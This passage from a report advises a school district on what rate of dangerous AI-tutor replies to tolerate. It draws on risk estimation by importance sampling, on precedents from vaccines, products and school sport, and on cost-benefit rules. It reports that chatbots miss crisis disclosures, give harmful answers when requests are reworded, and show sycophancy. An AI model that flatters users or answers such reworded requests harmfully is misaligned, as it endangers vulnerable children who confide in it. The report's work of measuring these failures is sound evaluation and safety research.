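where k is the number of replies, and h is 1 for a dangerous reply and 0 for any other. Suppose the copy writes 1,000 replies and 500 of them are dangerous, but each dangerous reply was 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The weighted total is 500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The same number of replies from the original would probably have included no failures.

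To show why such estimates are necessary, Angell and colleagues first sent 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply to each, but answered 74% harmfully at least once when they sampled 10,000 replies to each. Importance sampling gave roughly the same probabilities as this brute-force method with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It also worked for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users too readily, which Dinan and colleagues described as yea-saying.

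Reweighting makes the judge's mistakes more serious. An ordinary reply that the original model would write about as often as the copy has a weight of about 1. In the example above, wrongly marking one such reply as dangerous adds about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is ten times the true probability. A person should check the replies marked dangerous that have the largest weights before anyone relies on the result.

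Most vendors can't use this method without help, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Google doesn't have that access, so a district would have to ask the model's developer for the estimates. A vendor that uses an open-weight model could run the method itself and count as failures only the replies that would also get past the tutor's filters. Angell and colleagues tested only single messages and models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to conversations, but that requires a simulated user, which would have all the weaknesses of a simulated child.

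### Why a good estimate may not apply to pupils

Small changes in wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering one question about spreading hostility to foreigners harmfully was less than one in a million as originally worded, but about one in five for the worst rewording. A ten-year-old will word things in ways that no tester thought of, so even a precise estimate for one disclosure is weak evidence about the next child's version of it.

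A larger set of wordings helps. The researchers used 30% of the rephrased requests to reliably predict the worst risk among the other 70%, but the same software produced both groups. The vendor would learn more by collecting real messages from pilots, removing anything that identifies the pupils, and testing many rewordings of each.

Model updates can make an estimate out of date within weeks. OpenAI released one version of GPT-5 in August 2025 and an improved one that October. On the company's hard test conversations, the failure rate (the share of responses that were not as desired) fell from 23% to 9% for self-harm and suicide, and from 73% to 8% for psychosis and other severe symptoms. Both versions were called GPT-5, so a district that knew only the name would not have known which failure rate to use.

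OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced that ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about earlier signs of danger, because a request that looks harmless today may mean something else after what the user wrote yesterday. In tests on ChatGPT's default model at the time, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases where risk built up across separate conversations. A test that starts each conversation afresh can't measure this benefit. New York's ban on using personal information from earlier sessions may prevent vendors from offering this feature to children there, so the same tutor could have different failure rates in different states.

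The calculation also doesn't show how unevenly the failures may fall. The 2,700 risky pupil-weeks could belong to 2,700 pupils who each have one bad week, or to the same 75 pupils in every week of the year. The expected number of failures is 135 either way, but in the second case about 63 of the 75 pupils would experience at least one, and some would experience four or five. If the tutor misinterprets the way a particular child writes, it may fail that child every time.

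### From a failure to an injury

The weakest part of the estimate is the chance that a failure leads to an injury. The board needs to know how much a tutor's failure raises a child's chance of serious injury, because many children who receive a bad reply will come to no harm and some would be hurt even after a good one. Nobody appears to have measured this increase for an AI tutor, so the table uses invented values to show how much the estimate depends on it.

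| Extra chance of injury per failure | With 135 failures a year | With 13.5 failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | One injury every 9 months | One every 7 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | One every 7 years | One every 74 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | One every 74 years | One every 740 years |

The top row could be true without the public noticing. If a billion people use ChatGPT each week, 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal intent and it fails 5% of those, it would fail 75,000 people a week. If 1 in 100 of those failures led to a serious injury, that would be about 39,000 serious injuries a year. More than 700,000 people worldwide die by suicide every year and many more injure themselves, so even an increase of that size could be hard to see in national statistics. The small number of known lawsuits doesn't rule out the top row either.

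A direct study would be slow. No ethics committee would let researchers give bad replies to children in crisis, so they would have to compare children who happened to receive good and bad ones. Suppose that 2% of children in crisis are seriously injured within a month after a good reply, and 3% after a bad one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 3,800 children in each group. At 135 failures a year, the district would take 28 years to record that many bad replies. Even then, the comparison could mislead, because the children already at greatest risk may write in ways that confuse the tutor, and so receive more of the bad replies.

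That overlap also affects the arithmetic, because multiplying averages gives the right answer only if the quantities are unrelated. Suppose 2,430 of the 2,700 risky pupil-weeks are relatively mild, with a 2% failure rate and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a failure causes injury. In the other 270, the child is in severe danger, the failure rate is 32% and the chance of injury is 1 in 100. The average failure rate is still 5%, which gives the same 135 failures. Multiplying those 135 by the average chance of injury gives about 0.26 injuries a year, but calculating injuries for each group and adding them gives 0.91, more than three times as many. The board should therefore ask for separate estimates for mild and severe cases wherever the vendor has enough data.

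The board also should not combine the worst value of every quantity and treat the result as a forecast. If the weekly share, the conditional failure rate and the chance of injury could each be ten times too high or too low, the extreme cases differ from the central estimate by a factor of 1,000, but all three are unlikely to be off by that much in the same direction. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 50 either way (10 to the power of √3). With that much uncertainty, the board still cannot tell whether to expect an injury every few years or every few centuries. Failures are easier to estimate than injuries, and staff can count at least some of them after a launch, so the board has a firmer basis for setting a limit on failures.

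## Learning from thresholds for medicines, products and school activities

Doctors, product regulators and schools have decided for decades which rare harms to children to accept, so the board can compare its own limit with theirs. Their limits differ. American health officials stopped recommending a vaccine that would have killed roughly one infant in 3 million, while American high schools still play football, which kills about one player in 100,000 each year. The reasons for these decisions are at least as useful to the board as the rates.

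### Research on children

The American rules for research on children set their limits in words rather than numbers. They cover studies that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) funds or carries out, and they require an independent ethics board to place each study in one of four categories. HHS's *Children*, a guidance page, lists what each category requires besides the parents' permission and the child's agreement.

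| Risk to the child | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Nothing further |
| More than minimal, but the child may benefit directly | The benefit to these children justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good for them as under the available alternatives |
| A minor increase over minimal, with no direct benefit | The study resembles experiences the child already has, and should yield vital knowledge about the child's own condition |
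| Anything else | The study addresses a serious problem affecting children, and the health secretary approves it after consulting experts and the public |

*Minimal risk* means that harm is no more likely or severe than what people ordinarily face in daily life or a routine check-up. The definition does not specify whose daily life counts. Federal advisers have read it as the life of a healthy child in a safe place, because otherwise researchers could expose a child to danger just because the child already lived with danger.

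Ethics boards still disagree about what counts as minimal risk. The Children's Workgroup, a federal advisory group, wrote a report on the concept, hoping boards would apply it more consistently. When Shah and colleagues surveyed 188 board chairs for a 2004 paper, 23% called an allergy skin test minimal risk, 43% called it a minor increase over minimal risk and 27% thought it was riskier than that. To quantify minimal risk, Wendler and colleagues estimated in 2005 that one car trip carries about a 1 in 17 million risk of death for a child of 14 or under, and about 1 in 2.5 million for an older teenager. The regulations do not adopt any such figure.

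A school tutor most resembles research that may benefit the child directly. In such research, the children who bear the risk must also be the ones who benefit, so a tutor could fail this test while helping most pupils. In the Sierra Leone trial, pupils who were already strong at maths gained most, but the danger probably falls mainly on pupils in distress. An ethics board would not normally accept a risk to some children in order to raise other children's test scores.

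### Two generations of rotavirus vaccine

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Before routine vaccination in the United States, it led to 55,000 to 70,000 hospital stays and 20 to 60 deaths a year among children under five, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Monitoring of Intussusception after RotaTeq Vaccination*.

American regulators licensed RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine, in August 1998. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* records that in 27 earlier trials of rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and blocks. In the placebo group, 1 of 4,633 infants did. If the vaccines had no effect, at least five of the six cases would still fall in the vaccinated group about 39% of the time. The label listed intussusception as a possible side effect,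 and officials encouraged doctors to report cases.

By July 1999 they had received 15 reports, and CDC told doctors and parents to postpone vaccination, according to CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation*. Two investigations then found that intussusception was 20 to 30 times more common than expected in the two weeks after the first dose, which meant one or two extra cases for every 10,000 vaccinated infants. In October CDC's advisory committee on vaccines withdrew its recommendation, and the manufacturer took RotaShield off the market.

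Experts later lowered the estimate, which had initially been as high as 1 case in 2,500. Peter and Myers (2002), in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, summarise a workshop that settled on about 1 in 10,000, with a range from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,000. Some researchers thought even this was too high, because their studies of state hospital records gave rates as low as 1 in 302,000. They suspected that some of the obstructions would have happened anyway and the vaccine had only made them happen sooner. The workshop's panel found this intriguing but unproven. Only about 13% of infants had received the vaccine, so hospital totals would have changed little even if it was causing harm.

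At 1 case in 10,000, vaccinating all roughly 4 million babies born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 obstructions. According to Peter and Myers, the condition kills about 0.3% of children who get it in developed countries, which implies about one death a year. If the vaccine had prevented only half of the serious disease, it would have avoided at least 27,000 hospital stays and 10 deaths a year. By that count, officials gave up a vaccine that would have done far more good than harm.

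CDC gives two reasons for the decision. Intussusception is serious, and American doctors believed that rehydration drinks could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. The second reason holds only if people use the drinks, and a speaker at the workshop noted that relatively few did. A district that refuses an AI tutor because human tutors are safer has the same problem if it can't afford to hire any.

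The trade-off was different in poorer countries. Rotavirus was killing about 452,000 people a year worldwide, most of them small children, yet in 2001 only China was using a rotavirus vaccine. Peter and Myers conclude that people may accept quite different levels of rare harm in different settings. David Salisbury, a British health official, asked the workshop what risk the United States would have accepted to keep vaccinating, but Peter and Myers's summary includes no answer.

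The makers of the next two vaccines, RotaTeq and Rotarix, ran much larger trials, with more than 60,000 infants, before American regulators licensed them in 2006 and 2008, according to Mini-Sentinel's *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination In U.S. Infants*, a federal drug-safety report. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* notes that even trials of that size could not detect a risk below 1 in 10,000. The rule of three gives the same limit when there are no cases among 30,000 vaccinated infants. Wider use then revealed one to six extra obstructions per 100,000 infants. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccines* gives a similar range for American infants, one to five per 100,000.

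Health authorities generally kept recommending rotavirus vaccines because they prevented far more illness than they caused. *Quantitative Benefit-Risk Models Used for Rotavirus Vaccination*, a review of 14 studies, found that the vaccines prevented between 190 and 1,624 hospital stays for every one they caused. The American estimate was that they prevented 71 deaths for each one they caused.

A good ratio of benefits to harms doesn't always decide whether health authorities recommend a vaccine. Lamrani, Tubert-Bitter and colleagues (2017), in *A benefit–risk analysis of rotavirus vaccination, France, 2015*, estimated that vaccination prevented about 1,074 hospital stays a year and caused 5. Yet French health authorities had suspended their recommendation in 2015 after reports that two infants had died, and they restored it only in 2022.

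American policy has also become unsettled. In January 2026 the CDC stopped routinely recommending the rotavirus vaccine and left the choice to parents and their doctors. CIDRAP's *Switching rotavirus vaccination to shared clinical decision may increase serious illness, costs* describes a model in which a 10% to 30% fall in vaccination would add 1,500 to 4,500 hospital stays by the time children turned two. It also quotes a leading paediatrician who said no new data lay behind the wider controversy over vaccines. A court suspended the change in March, according to Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026). Mosbergen's *What Trump’s Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order in August that again called for fewer childhood vaccine recommendations. KFF expected the order to have little immediate effect,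 according to its *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026).

### Antidepressants and the effects of a warning

In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered that antidepressants carry its strongest type of warning, a black-bordered box on the label, about suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and teenagers who take them. FDA staff had pooled 24 short trials of nine drugs, with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on a drug showed suicidal thinking or behaviour, compared with about 2% of those on a placebo. No patient in the trials died by suicide. About half of the patients were taking a drug, so by the rule of three, the absence of suicides rules out only a suicide rate above roughly 1 in 700 among those patients.

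The FDA kept the drugs available because they help some patients and because depression can itself lead to suicide. Bridge and colleagues pooled 27 trials in 2007 and found that 61% of depressed young patients improved on a drug and 50% on a placebo, so about one in ten improved because of the drug. They estimated the extra risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts at about 1 in 140, lower than the FDA's estimate of 1 in 50. In its warning, the FDA told doctors to watch patients closely, especially in the first few months of treatment.

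Some researchers think the warning itself did harm. Lu and colleagues reported in 2014 that antidepressant use among American adolescents fell by about 31% compared with the earlier trend, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by about 22%. They found no change in deaths by suicide, and critics replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts. But Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024 and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and that both poisonings and suicide deaths had increased afterwards.

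The evidence that young people got less treatment after the FDA's warning is fairly strong, but the evidence about deaths is weaker because it comes mainly from comparing the years before and after the warning, when much else in teenagers' lives was changing. Still, the FDA meant only to make doctors more careful, but many seem to have prescribed less. A district that sends parents an alarming letter about a tutor could also get a response it didn't intend.

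### Unreasonable risk in consumer products

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission can set a mandatory standard only to reduce an "unreasonable risk" of injury. The law sets no numerical threshold for this. In *Forester* (1977), a case about bicycles, a federal appeals court said that the severity of the injury, adjusted for its likelihood, must outweigh the harm the rule would do to manufacturers and consumers. This test is close to Learned Hand's formula for negligence. The Commission must also find that the benefits of a standard bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and choose the least burdensome version that would adequately reduce the risk.

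A very small risk can be hard to regulate on this basis, even when the injury is terrible. In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive* (1978), another appeals court struck down a requirement for warning signs on swimming pool slides. The risk of paralysis was about 1 in 10 million, and the Commission had too little evidence that signs would reduce it.

Companies must report a danger before anyone knows how often it causes harm. If a manufacturer or retailer has information that reasonably suggests a defect "could create" a substantial hazard, or that a product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, it must tell the US Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. A company that isn't sure may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. In 2023 Peloton agreed to pay about $19 million, partly for reporting too late. By the time it told the Commission, it had more than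 150 reports of people, pets or objects going under the back of a treadmill, and one child had died.

The Commission had no reliable injury rate for inclined infant sleepers either. Fisher-Price sold about 4.7 million Rock 'n Play sleepers, which appealed to parents because babies settled easily in them. It recalled them in April 2019 after reports of more than 30 deaths. By January 2023, reported deaths had reached about 100, or one for every 47,000 sleepers sold.

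That figure can't show how many deaths the sleepers caused. About one American baby in 1,100 dies suddenly and unexpectedly, usually during sleep, so some of these babies might have died in a flat crib too. Tests of how babies move gave better evidence. Erin Mannen, an engineer who studied the products for the Commission, found that the slope made it easier for a baby to roll over and more tiring to stay in a safe position afterwards. None of the sleepers Mannen tested was safe for sleep.

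Congress banned the sale of infant sleepers with a slope of more than 10 degrees from November 2022. Parents lost some convenience, but they could already buy flat cribs and bassinets for the same purpose.

### Playgrounds, school trips and football

In 2012 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, agreed a statement on children's play with the Play Safety Forum, a group of play and safety organisations. They told schools and councils to weigh the risks of play against its benefits instead of trying to eliminate risk, because children learn to handle danger partly by meeting manageable amounts of it.

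In a risk-benefit assessment, staff write down what children gain from a climbing frame, how it might hurt them, what the other options are and why they chose one. They don't have to quantify the benefits or the risks. The Forum has estimated that a child dies on a British playground about once every three or four years. With about 12 million children in the country, each child's risk of dying this way is roughly 1 in 40 million a year. Broken arms are far more common.

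The Forum also separates risks that a child can see and learn from, such as the height of a climbing frame, from hidden ones, such as a rotten beam. Hidden risks have no benefit, and staff should remove them. Most of an AI tutor's catastrophic risk is hidden, because a child can't tell when the next reply will be dangerous.

School trips have a similar history. In March 1993 four teenagers from a Plymouth school died while canoeing in Lyme Bay with an activity centre whose former instructors had warned its management about safety. A jury convicted the company and its managing director of manslaughter. Parliament allowed such trips to continue, since they give many pupils their only experience of the outdoors, but in 1995 it passed a law requiring centres that sell certain adventure activities to children to have a licence. It left ordinary outings, such as museum visits, to schools' judgement.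 Nobody keeps a full count of school trips, so it is hard to calculate a death rate.

American football is far more dangerous than playgrounds. Boden and colleagues counted 243 deaths among high-school and college players between 1990 and 2010, about 1 per 100,000 players a year. Roughly two thirds were from causes such as heart failure and heatstroke, not from blows. Boden and colleagues had earlier found that about 1.1 in every 100,000 high-school players suffered a catastrophic neck injury each year.

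Schools have kept football for the exercise, friendship and local pride it brings, and have made it safer by changing the rules. In 1976 the authorities banned players from using the head as the main point of contact when hitting an opponent. Torg and colleagues recorded 34 cases of permanent paralysis in all four limbs that year and 5 in 1984. The new rule cost almost nothing, and a district would have found it hard to defend refusing to adopt it.

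### Britain's numerical limits and ALARP

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide to its decisions, gives limits that apply across many activities. Under these limits, no one should impose a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year on a member of the public for the wider good of society. The limit for workers is 1 in 1,000 a year. For both groups, HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. These limits grew out of debates about nuclear power, and the tolerability of risk is still central to the framework of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator.

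HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards, explains what a company must do at each level of risk. Above the upper limit, it has to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Between the limits, it must show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, with a more thorough demonstration for greater risks. Below 1 in a million, it can usually rely on good practice, as long as the practice is up to date and relevant to its operations.

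The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal decided that an employer could leave out a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. As a formula, the employer must take the precaution unless

B > F × P × L,

where F is the *disproportion factor* and the other letters mean the same as in Learned Hand's formula. HSE has suggested an F of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

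Hand's formula is the same test with F set at 1. Under that formula, spending $20,000 a year on a weekend alert reader was worthwhile if it prevented one injury valued at more than $2 million every hundred years. With F at 2, the spending is required if the injury is valued at more than $1 million, and with F at 10, if it is valued at more than $200,000.

People often misuse these limits, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in the title of *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. One easy mistake is to average the risk over people who hardly face it. Suppose a tutor contributed to one death every ten years among the district's 50,000 pupils. The average risk would be 1 in 500,000 a year, well under the upper limit. If only the 500 pupils in the greatest distress were in danger, their risk would be 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the limit.

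The limits also fit children badly. In Britain and the United States, very roughly 1 child in 10,000 aged 5 to 14 dies each year from all causes, so a risk at the upper limit would roughly double a child's chance of dying that year. HSE treats its figures as guidelines that may need adjusting where the public is especially concerned, and few hazards concern people more than those to schoolchildren. The figures cover only deaths, so they can't be applied directly to serious injury or sexual abuse.

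### The precedents side by side

The table gives annual risks per child where possible. The vaccine risks arise once, in infancy, and their death rates are calculated from the 0.3% of cases that are fatal in developed countries.

| Precedent | Benefit | Serious harm per child per year | Deaths per child per year | Decision and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal-risk research | New knowledge | No number set | No number set | Allowed, because daily life is as risky |
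| First rotavirus vaccine | Less severe diarrhoea | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3 million | Withdrawn, because rehydration seemed a good alternative |
| Later rotavirus vaccines in the US | Less severe diarrhoea | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7 million to 1 in 33 million | Kept, because the benefit was far larger |
| Antidepressants | About one patient in ten improves | 1 in 50, within weeks or months (suicidal thinking or behaviour) | None in the trials | Kept with a warning, because depression is dangerous too |
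| Inclined infant sleepers | Babies settle easily | No reliable figure | 1 reported death per 47,000 sold | Banned, because flat beds do the same job |
| British playgrounds | Play and confidence | Mostly minor injuries and fractures | 1 in 40 million | Kept, because children learn from some risk |
| School adventure trips | Outdoor experience | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | Kept, with licences for activity centres |
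| American football | Exercise and friendship | 1 in 90,000 (high-school neck injuries) | 1 in 100,000 | Kept, with safer rules |
| HSE's upper limit for the public | Wider good of society | No number set | 1 in 10,000 | Above this, unacceptable |
| HSE's lower limit | Any | No number set | 1 in a million | Below this, broadly acceptable |

The decisions don't follow the death rates. Schools kept football, which is about 30 times as deadly as the first rotavirus vaccine would have been. Whether there was a safer substitute and whether families chose the risk explain more. Regulators gave up the vaccine and the sleepers when they thought families could get much the same benefit more safely from a drink or a flat crib, but football has no similar substitute. Families also choose football knowing that it is rough, while parents had healthy babies vaccinated because officials had advised it.

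### Where the comparison with a tutor breaks down

The harm from the RotaShield vaccine was relatively easy to trace. The vaccine sent infants to hospital, usually within two weeks of a dose, with a condition that normally affects only one child in 2,000 to 3,000 before the first birthday. Harm from an AI tutor would be harder to trace. Its words may affect a child over several weeks, alongside a quarrel at home or a break-up, and about one American high-school student in five seriously considers suicide in a given year anyway. If a tutor raised that share by one student in 10,000, a randomised trial would need about 250 million pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

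In the United States, a company may also argue that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words, a defence unavailable to makers of infant sleepers. In May 2025, the Florida judge in the Character.AI case was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, but that was an early ruling.

None of the precedents involves sexual abuse. Schools accept that a few children will break an arm on a climbing frame, but they don't accept even one assault by staff in return for better teaching. The board can therefore learn little from these rates about how to handle sexual or grooming content.

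The rate for a vaccine also stays useful for years because the manufacturer can't change the formula without regulators' approval. An update can change a tutor's failure rate overnight, as happened between the two versions of GPT-5. When Peter and Myers wrote, experts didn't know whether vaccines made from other rotavirus strains would carry the same danger, and the new vaccines went through large trials. A tutor with a new model is more like a vaccine made from a new strain than a new batch of the old vaccine, even if the vendor keeps the product name.

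A vaccine prevents hospital stays and causes a few, so researchers can compare the two numbers directly. An AI tutor's benefit is learning, and a gain of 0.07 standard deviations can't be measured in the same unit as a child's serious injury. Playgrounds and school sport are a better guide, because schools already weigh confidence and enjoyment against injuries without a common unit. But a pupil can avoid the football team more easily than a tutor that the whole maths class uses, so the tutor's risk is closer to the imposed risks for which HSE set its upper limit.

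## Choosing a tolerable rate and weighing it against the benefit

A pupil can't easily avoid a tutor that the whole class uses, so the example district's board has to decide on pupils' behalf how much risk is acceptable. It could follow any of four rules:

- choose the option with the greatest expected benefit, after subtracting the expected harm;
- refuse any tutor whose risk is above a fixed limit;
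- set a limit and also keep reducing the risk beneath it, as ALARP requires;
- accept a tutor only if it is no more dangerous than whatever pupils would use instead.

The maths tutor has about 13.5 expected failures a year and the general chatbot has about 135. If one failure in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, the four rules give conflicting results for these two products, even when the board uses the same estimates throughout.

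### Putting learning and injuries in dollars

To calculate an expected benefit, the board needs a common unit, and economists normally use money. Pupils in Tennessee who were offered Khan Academy with its AI tutor gained about 0.07 standard deviations a year. A human tutor who raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations costs about $3,000 per pupil, or $10,000 per standard deviation, so the same gain from human tutors would cost about $700 per pupil. Across 50,000 pupils, that is $35 million a year. The licences, at about $15 each, are cheap enough to leave out.

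The learning may be worth much more to a child than human tutors charge for it. Using American tax records, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff reported in 2014 that people who scored one standard deviation higher at school earned roughly 12% more as adults, after allowing for differences in background. If a 12-year-old's future earnings are worth $500,000 today, a gain of one standard deviation is worth $60,000 and a gain of 0.07 standard deviations is worth $4,200. These estimates are probably too high, because gains in test scores often fade and the higher scorers may have had other advantages.

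For injuries, American regulators start from the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the figure the U.S. Department of Transportation uses for 2025. It isn't the price of any particular child's life.

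Regulators have disagreed about whether to value children's lives more highly than adults'. CPSC (2024), the American product safety regulator, announced that it would double the value it places on saving a child's life, to $26 million, because Americans spend more to protect children than to protect themselves. In February 2026 it returned to one value for all ages. It explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence for doubling came from only four studies, including surveys of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that the value would halve on a child's 18th birthday. *A Tale of the Tails*, a scholarly article, also opposes a premium for children. The Federal Register notice cites a median of about $7 million from older American research, so a board could defend any figure between $7 million and $26 million.

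If the board cautiously counts every serious injury as a death, the tutor breaks even when

failures per year = (pupils × gain × value of a standard deviation) ÷ (value of an injury × chance that a failure leads to one).

With the starting values, that is

(50,000 × 0.07 × $10,000) ÷ ($14.2 million × 1/1,000) ≈ 2,460 failures a year.

The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row. The failure rates assume 10 million conversations a year.

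| Assumption changed | Break-even failures a year | Break-even overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,460 | 1 in 4,100 |
| A standard deviation is worth $60,000 | 14,800 | 1 in 680 |
| The AI adds only 0.007 standard deviations to what exercises would teach | 246 | 1 in 41,000 |
| An injury costs $7 million | 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| An injury costs $26 million | 1,350 | 1 in 7,400 |
| One failure in 100 leads to an injury | 246 | 1 in 41,000 |
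| One failure in 10,000 leads to an injury | 24,600 | 1 in 410 |
| 0.007 gain, $26 million and 1 in 100 together | 13 | 1 in 740,000 |

The chance that a failure leads to an injury changes the answer a hundredfold, and the value of the learning could change it almost as much. The value of a child's life changes it less than fourfold, though people at a public meeting would probably argue most fiercely about it. Both products pass comfortably in every row except the last, where the maths tutor roughly breaks even and the general chatbot fails at ten times the tolerable rate.

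This rule would permit a trade-off that hardly anyone would vote for. At the starting values, 2,460 failures a year mean about 2.5 serious injuries, which the calculation counts as deaths. A board that cared only about the total would buy a tutor it expected to kill two or three of its pupils every year, provided the other 50,000 each gained about one mark on a maths test.

### Setting a limit and going below it

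A fixed limit rules out that outcome, but only if the board applies it to the pupils most at risk. HSE's upper limit for the public is a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year. Averaged over all 50,000 pupils, that would allow five deaths a year, twice as many as the break-even calculation allows. If the board instead applies the limit to the 500 pupils in the greatest distress, and assumes that they bear all the risk, the limit allows one death every 20 years. That corresponds to 50 failures a year, or one in 200,000 conversations. The maths tutor is within this limit, and the general chatbot is well above it.

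ALARP would also require the district to improve the maths tutor. Suppose paying someone $20,000 a year to read alerts at weekends would prevent a tenth of the tutor's failures. That would avoid 0.00135 injuries a year, a benefit worth about $19,000, which is slightly less than the cost. The expected-benefit calculation would therefore narrowly reject the precaution. With a disproportion factor of 2, the lowest HSE has suggested, the district would have to pay for any precaution with the same benefit that cost up to about $38,000 a year.

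The same reasoning applies to the chat window. If the exercises alone would give pupils nine tenths of the gain, switching off the chat would lose learning worth $3.5 million a year. It would also prevent expected injuries valued at about $190,000, or $1.9 million with a disproportion factor of 10. The district could therefore keep the chat, but only by assuming that it provides the other tenth of the gain, which nobody has yet demonstrated. If the chat adds less than about 0.004 standard deviations of learning, ALARP would require the district to switch it off.

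### Comparing the tutor with what it replaces

Under the "no worse than the alternative" rule, almost everything depends on the alternative. Every AI tutor is more dangerous than practice exercises.

The maths tutor might pass if it is judged against the chatbots that pupils use at home. If those chatbots fail the district's pupils 135 times a year, the tutor would break even by drawing away a tenth of their risky conversations, which is a lot to expect of a maths tutor. This rule also ignores learning. A district that followed it would reject a tutor that doubled pupils' progress but caused one extra failure a century. It would also accept a useless tutor, as long as it was slightly safer than ChatGPT.

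| Rule | Failures allowed a year | Maths tutor (13.5) | General chatbot (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest expected benefit | 2,460 | Buy | Buy, unless another option does better |
| Fixed limit for the 500 most exposed pupils | 50 | Buy | Refuse |
| ALARP beneath that limit | 50, and fewer where precautions are affordable | Buy, and pay for weekend alerts | Refuse |
| No worse than exercises | 0 | Refuse | Refuse |

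The board can combine the rules, most sensibly by applying the limit first, then ALARP, and then choosing the remaining option with the greatest expected benefit. The comparison with exercises is still useful, because the vendor has to explain what the chat adds. With the rules in this order, the board would choose the maths tutor. But if one failure in 100 led to an injury, the limit would fall to 5 failures a year and the board would have to refuse both products. If only one in 10,000 did, the limit would rise to 500 and both could pass.

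### Common Sense Media's 95% mark

A board that doesn't want to set its own rate could borrow a published standard. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. It doesn't require 100% because people don't achieve that either. Common Sense Media notes that America's 988 crisis line requires its centres to screen every contact for suicidal thoughts, and places 95% in the upper range of what crisis lines have been shown to achieve.

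Of 214 prompts that called for a hotline or a medical referral, Google's AI Overview gave one for 58% and its AI Mode for 77%. A Google spokesman said in Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026) that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and didn't reflect how people use Search. That may be fair for some of the prompts, but AI Overview also missed 29% of explicit statements about suicide.

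To check how strict 95% is, Common Sense Media applies the national suicide rate to Google's roughly 270 million American users and estimates that about 38,000 of them die by suicide each year. A product that missed 5% would miss about 1,900 of these people a year, or five a day. This assumes that each of them gives exactly one signal in a search, so the true figure for this group could be far lower. But it leaves out everyone who is in danger and survives. About 3.5 million American high-school students seriously consider suicide each year, and if each told a chatbot once, a 5% miss rate would mean 175,000 missed disclosures.

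In the example district, a 5% miss rate produces the 135 failures a year. The general chatbot would have to respond properly in about 98% of the weeks when a pupil has a risky conversation to stay within the limit of 50. The maths tutor, which has far fewer such conversations, could miss 18% and stay within the limit, although ALARP would still require any affordable improvement. A single pass mark is therefore too lenient for a product that children confide in, and the board should set each product's mark according to how many risky conversations it expects.

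A product can score 95% in a test when its true detection rate is lower. To be 95% confident that it detects more than 95% of disclosures like those in a 214-prompt test, testers could allow only 5 misses, a score of nearly 98%. The mark also covers only *clear* disclosures. AI Overview caught 71% of explicit statements about suicide but only about half of the indirect ones, so the board needs a separate mark for those.

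Common Sense Media argues that vigilance matters more than precision, because offering crisis resources to someone who doesn't need them does no harm. The two reviews it cites are about asking people whether they have suicidal thoughts, which is slightly different from giving them a hotline number. The claim is still plausible for crisis resources, but less so for alerts to staff. If the software wrongly flagged 1% of 10 million conversations, the district would receive 500 false alarms every school day, and staff could easily miss the real alarms.

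### How the ratings combine likelihood and severity

The Institute rates each harm by its consequence and its likelihood. These are the two most serious of its five rows:

| Consequence | Unlikely | Infrequent | Occasional | Probable | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | Moderate | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Severe | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

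A severe harm therefore rates at least High even when it is unlikely. Strengths elsewhere can't offset it, because the overall rating isn't an average. This rule is close to a fixed limit, and it avoids the unattractive result of the expected-benefit sum, where enough small gains in maths could outweigh a death.

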